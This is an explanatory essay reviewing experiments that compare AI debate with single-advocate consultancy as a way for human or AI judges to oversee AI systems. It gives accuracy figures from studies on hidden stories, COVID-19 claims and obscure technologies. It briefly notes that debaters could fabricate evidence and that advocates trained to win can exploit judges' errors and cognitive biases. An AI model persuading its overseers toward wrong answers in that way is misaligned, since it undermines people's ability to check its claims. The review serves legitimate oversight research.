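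Researchers study the problem with two set-ups, consultancy and debate. Both start with a question, two possible answers and a judge who doesn't know which is correct. In consultancy, the experimenter assigns a single AI system one of the answers, which is correct half the time. The system argues for it, the judge asks questions, and the system replies. After a few rounds, the judge picks an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers. Usually both write their arguments at the same time, then read each other's and respond in the next round. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides. Some versions also let the judge question the debaters.

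In a consultancy, the judge gets one-sided evidence, as did the students who read only Thornton's side of the dispute with the drug store. Unlike those students, the judge can ask about the other side, but only the one advocate is there to answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge.

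### Stories that the judge could not read

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest debaters would tend to win. Their only experiment at the time was a basic one with images.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success with written arguments. People, most of them from New York University's debate team, played the advocates and argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates (two advocates) and 74% of 96 consultancies (one advocate). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 times in 100.

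Consultants showed judges an average of 5.8% of the story's text, compared with 3.5% for debaters. Judges in consultancies therefore had more genuine evidence but did worse, presumably because one side had picked all of it. They could ask questions, but this is of limited use to a judge who doesn't know what is in the story. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

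The researchers began the consultancies months after the debates and with a partly different set of people, which weakens the comparison. Debate's advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

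More capable set-ups soon produced a different result. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden stories and verified quotations. People judging AI debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancies and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The consultant could write 300 words per round and each debater 150, so judges read about the same amount either way. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

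Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, for example by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and selecting the one most likely to convince a judge. With AI judges, this raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. A more persuasive consultant is more likely to mislead the judge when it is wrong. In a debate, the advocate for the right answer also becomes more persuasive, and in these experiments it improved more than its opponent.

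Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results depended on the advocates having a text that the judge could not read. They used AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only on the tasks with a hidden text, and made little or no difference on the others.

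A hidden text makes such a difference because two opponents will each quote passages that the judge cannot otherwise see, and the judge can trust the quotations. Without a text, the judge gets only arguments, and may be no better at checking them than at answering the question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

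### Judges who already have opinions

People don't have strong views about a science-fiction story they haven't read, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. They judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks, before and after a session with GPT-4o. The AI advocates could cite reference sources. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table shows how often judges were right.

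| Judges | Set-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. The advantage of debate was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 among sceptical ones, and the smaller difference was not statistically significant. Debate improved accuracy equally in both groups, by about 7 points, so the groups differed in how they responded to a consultant. That difference is uncertain, because an analysis that allowed for each person judging several claims found that chance alone would produce a contrast at least this large about 13 times in 100.

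Harmful reversals, in which a judge switches from a right answer to a wrong one, account for much of the gap. Among mainstream judges, they happened in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the set-ups.

Consultancy also made people overconfident. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became about 20 points more confident in consultancies and 10 points more confident in debates. Rahman and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's confidence and whether they were right. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing one advocate they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

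The problem with the consultancies was that the consultant moved judges about as far towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. The share of judges who agreed with consultants arguing for the right answer rose from 62% before the session to 84% afterwards. For consultants arguing for the wrong answer, it rose from 39% to 63%.

### A test without strong opinions or a hidden text

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. In one case, judges had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or paid for research into them and then decided they weren't viable. The advocates were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each judge took part in only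 one session and answered before and after it.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after the session | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

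(The paper gives a total of 507 people, but these groups add up to 493.)

The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but the small fall after consultancy was not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. A direct comparison of debate and consultancy would be stronger evidence, but they report none for human judges.

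The published figures allow a rough comparison of the two groups. After the session, 53 of the 92 debate judges and 39 of the 80 consultancy judges were right, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The difference in how much each group changed favours debate more strongly, since chance would produce it only about 3 times in 100. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It may have started lower partly because only 51% of its members held the correct general view of their topic beforehand, compared with 60% of the consultancy group.

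The two groups that went on to a discussion also provide evidence about the effect of debate, because their members read debates and answered again before talking to anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, which had 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so 10 points is a better estimate of the effect than the headline 16. The difference from consultancy is then about 13 points, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

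The evidence on harmful reversals is much stronger. Among people who started with the right answer, 18 of 41 (44%) gave it up after a consultancy, compared with 25 of 157 (16%) after a debate. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and it matches what Rahman and colleagues found among mainstream judges. People who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often in both set-ups, 41% after consultancy and 35% after debate. Hearing two opposing advocates instead of one seems mainly to protect people who are already right.

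Consultancy again raised confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. Similarly, students who read only one side of a lawsuit were slightly more certain of their predictions than students who read both.

The set-ups differed in more than the number of advocates. Each advocate could write up to 100 words per turn, so debate judges could read twice as much argument as consultancy judges. Consultancy judges also asked questions, while debate judges only read. The average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, which suggests that the researchers recruited the two groups separately. Reading more, or being paid more to read carefully, could explain some of the difference in reversals.

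### Groups of judges and AI judges

In their analysis, Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three from judges who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Because the groups reused existing answers, they add no independent evidence that debate works. The results do suggest that combining judges' votes can slightly improve accuracy with little extra effort.

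Talking to other judges made people more confident but no more accurate. Everyone in these groups had already read both sides, so nobody could offer an argument the others hadn't seen. Discussion might help more if group members had heard different advocates.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. When Claude Sonnet 4 had no instructions about what to believe, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debates and from 84% to 77% after consultancies. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma was right 68% of the time when it read the correct side's argument first, and 27% when it read it second. The larger models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, AI judges could learn about the story only from the advocates, and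 were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI models debated 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before an AI judge. When the models took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings, a good reason to have both sides write at once. Models were also more persuasive when they defended the view they had expressed before the debate. The questions had no agreed answer and the study had no human judges, so it can't show whether debate brings anyone closer to the truth.

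Advocates trained to win can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Human judges are vulnerable too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved people's verdicts towards whichever side used them.

### Advisers who are usually right

A consultant with a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer tests people much more harshly than most advisers do. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, and Kenton and colleagues say it is probably easy for debate to beat.

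The COVID-19 results give an idea of how much this matters. Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant were right in a share q of sessions and judges responded in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

With q at 0.7, judges would be right 70% of the time, the same as after debates. With q at 0.9, they would be right 79% of the time, so a single adviser who is usually right would serve people better than two who disagree. Judges who believed everything this adviser told them would be right 90% of the time. The calculation is only a guide, because people might trust an adviser more if they knew its record, and a model might argue differently for an answer it had chosen itself.

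Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges with a consultant that chose which answer to argue for. The judges were equally convinced whether it chose correctly or not. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges accepted correct answers a little less often and wrong answers much less often. Whether an opponent is worth adding therefore depends on how often the consultant is right.

Two other studies avoid forcing an adviser to defend a falsehood. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people consult an ordinary, unreliable chatbot on difficult questions. These people did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses AI judges to compare debate with a fairer form of consultancy. Carro and colleagues report that debate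 helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

None of these experiments asked judges in a consultancy to rate the missing side's arguments before deciding, although that task more than halved the effect of one-sided evidence in the jury experiments. Adding a group of consultancy judges given this task would show how much of debate's advantage comes from hearing an opponent's arguments, and how much a judge can gain just by remembering that the other side has arguments.
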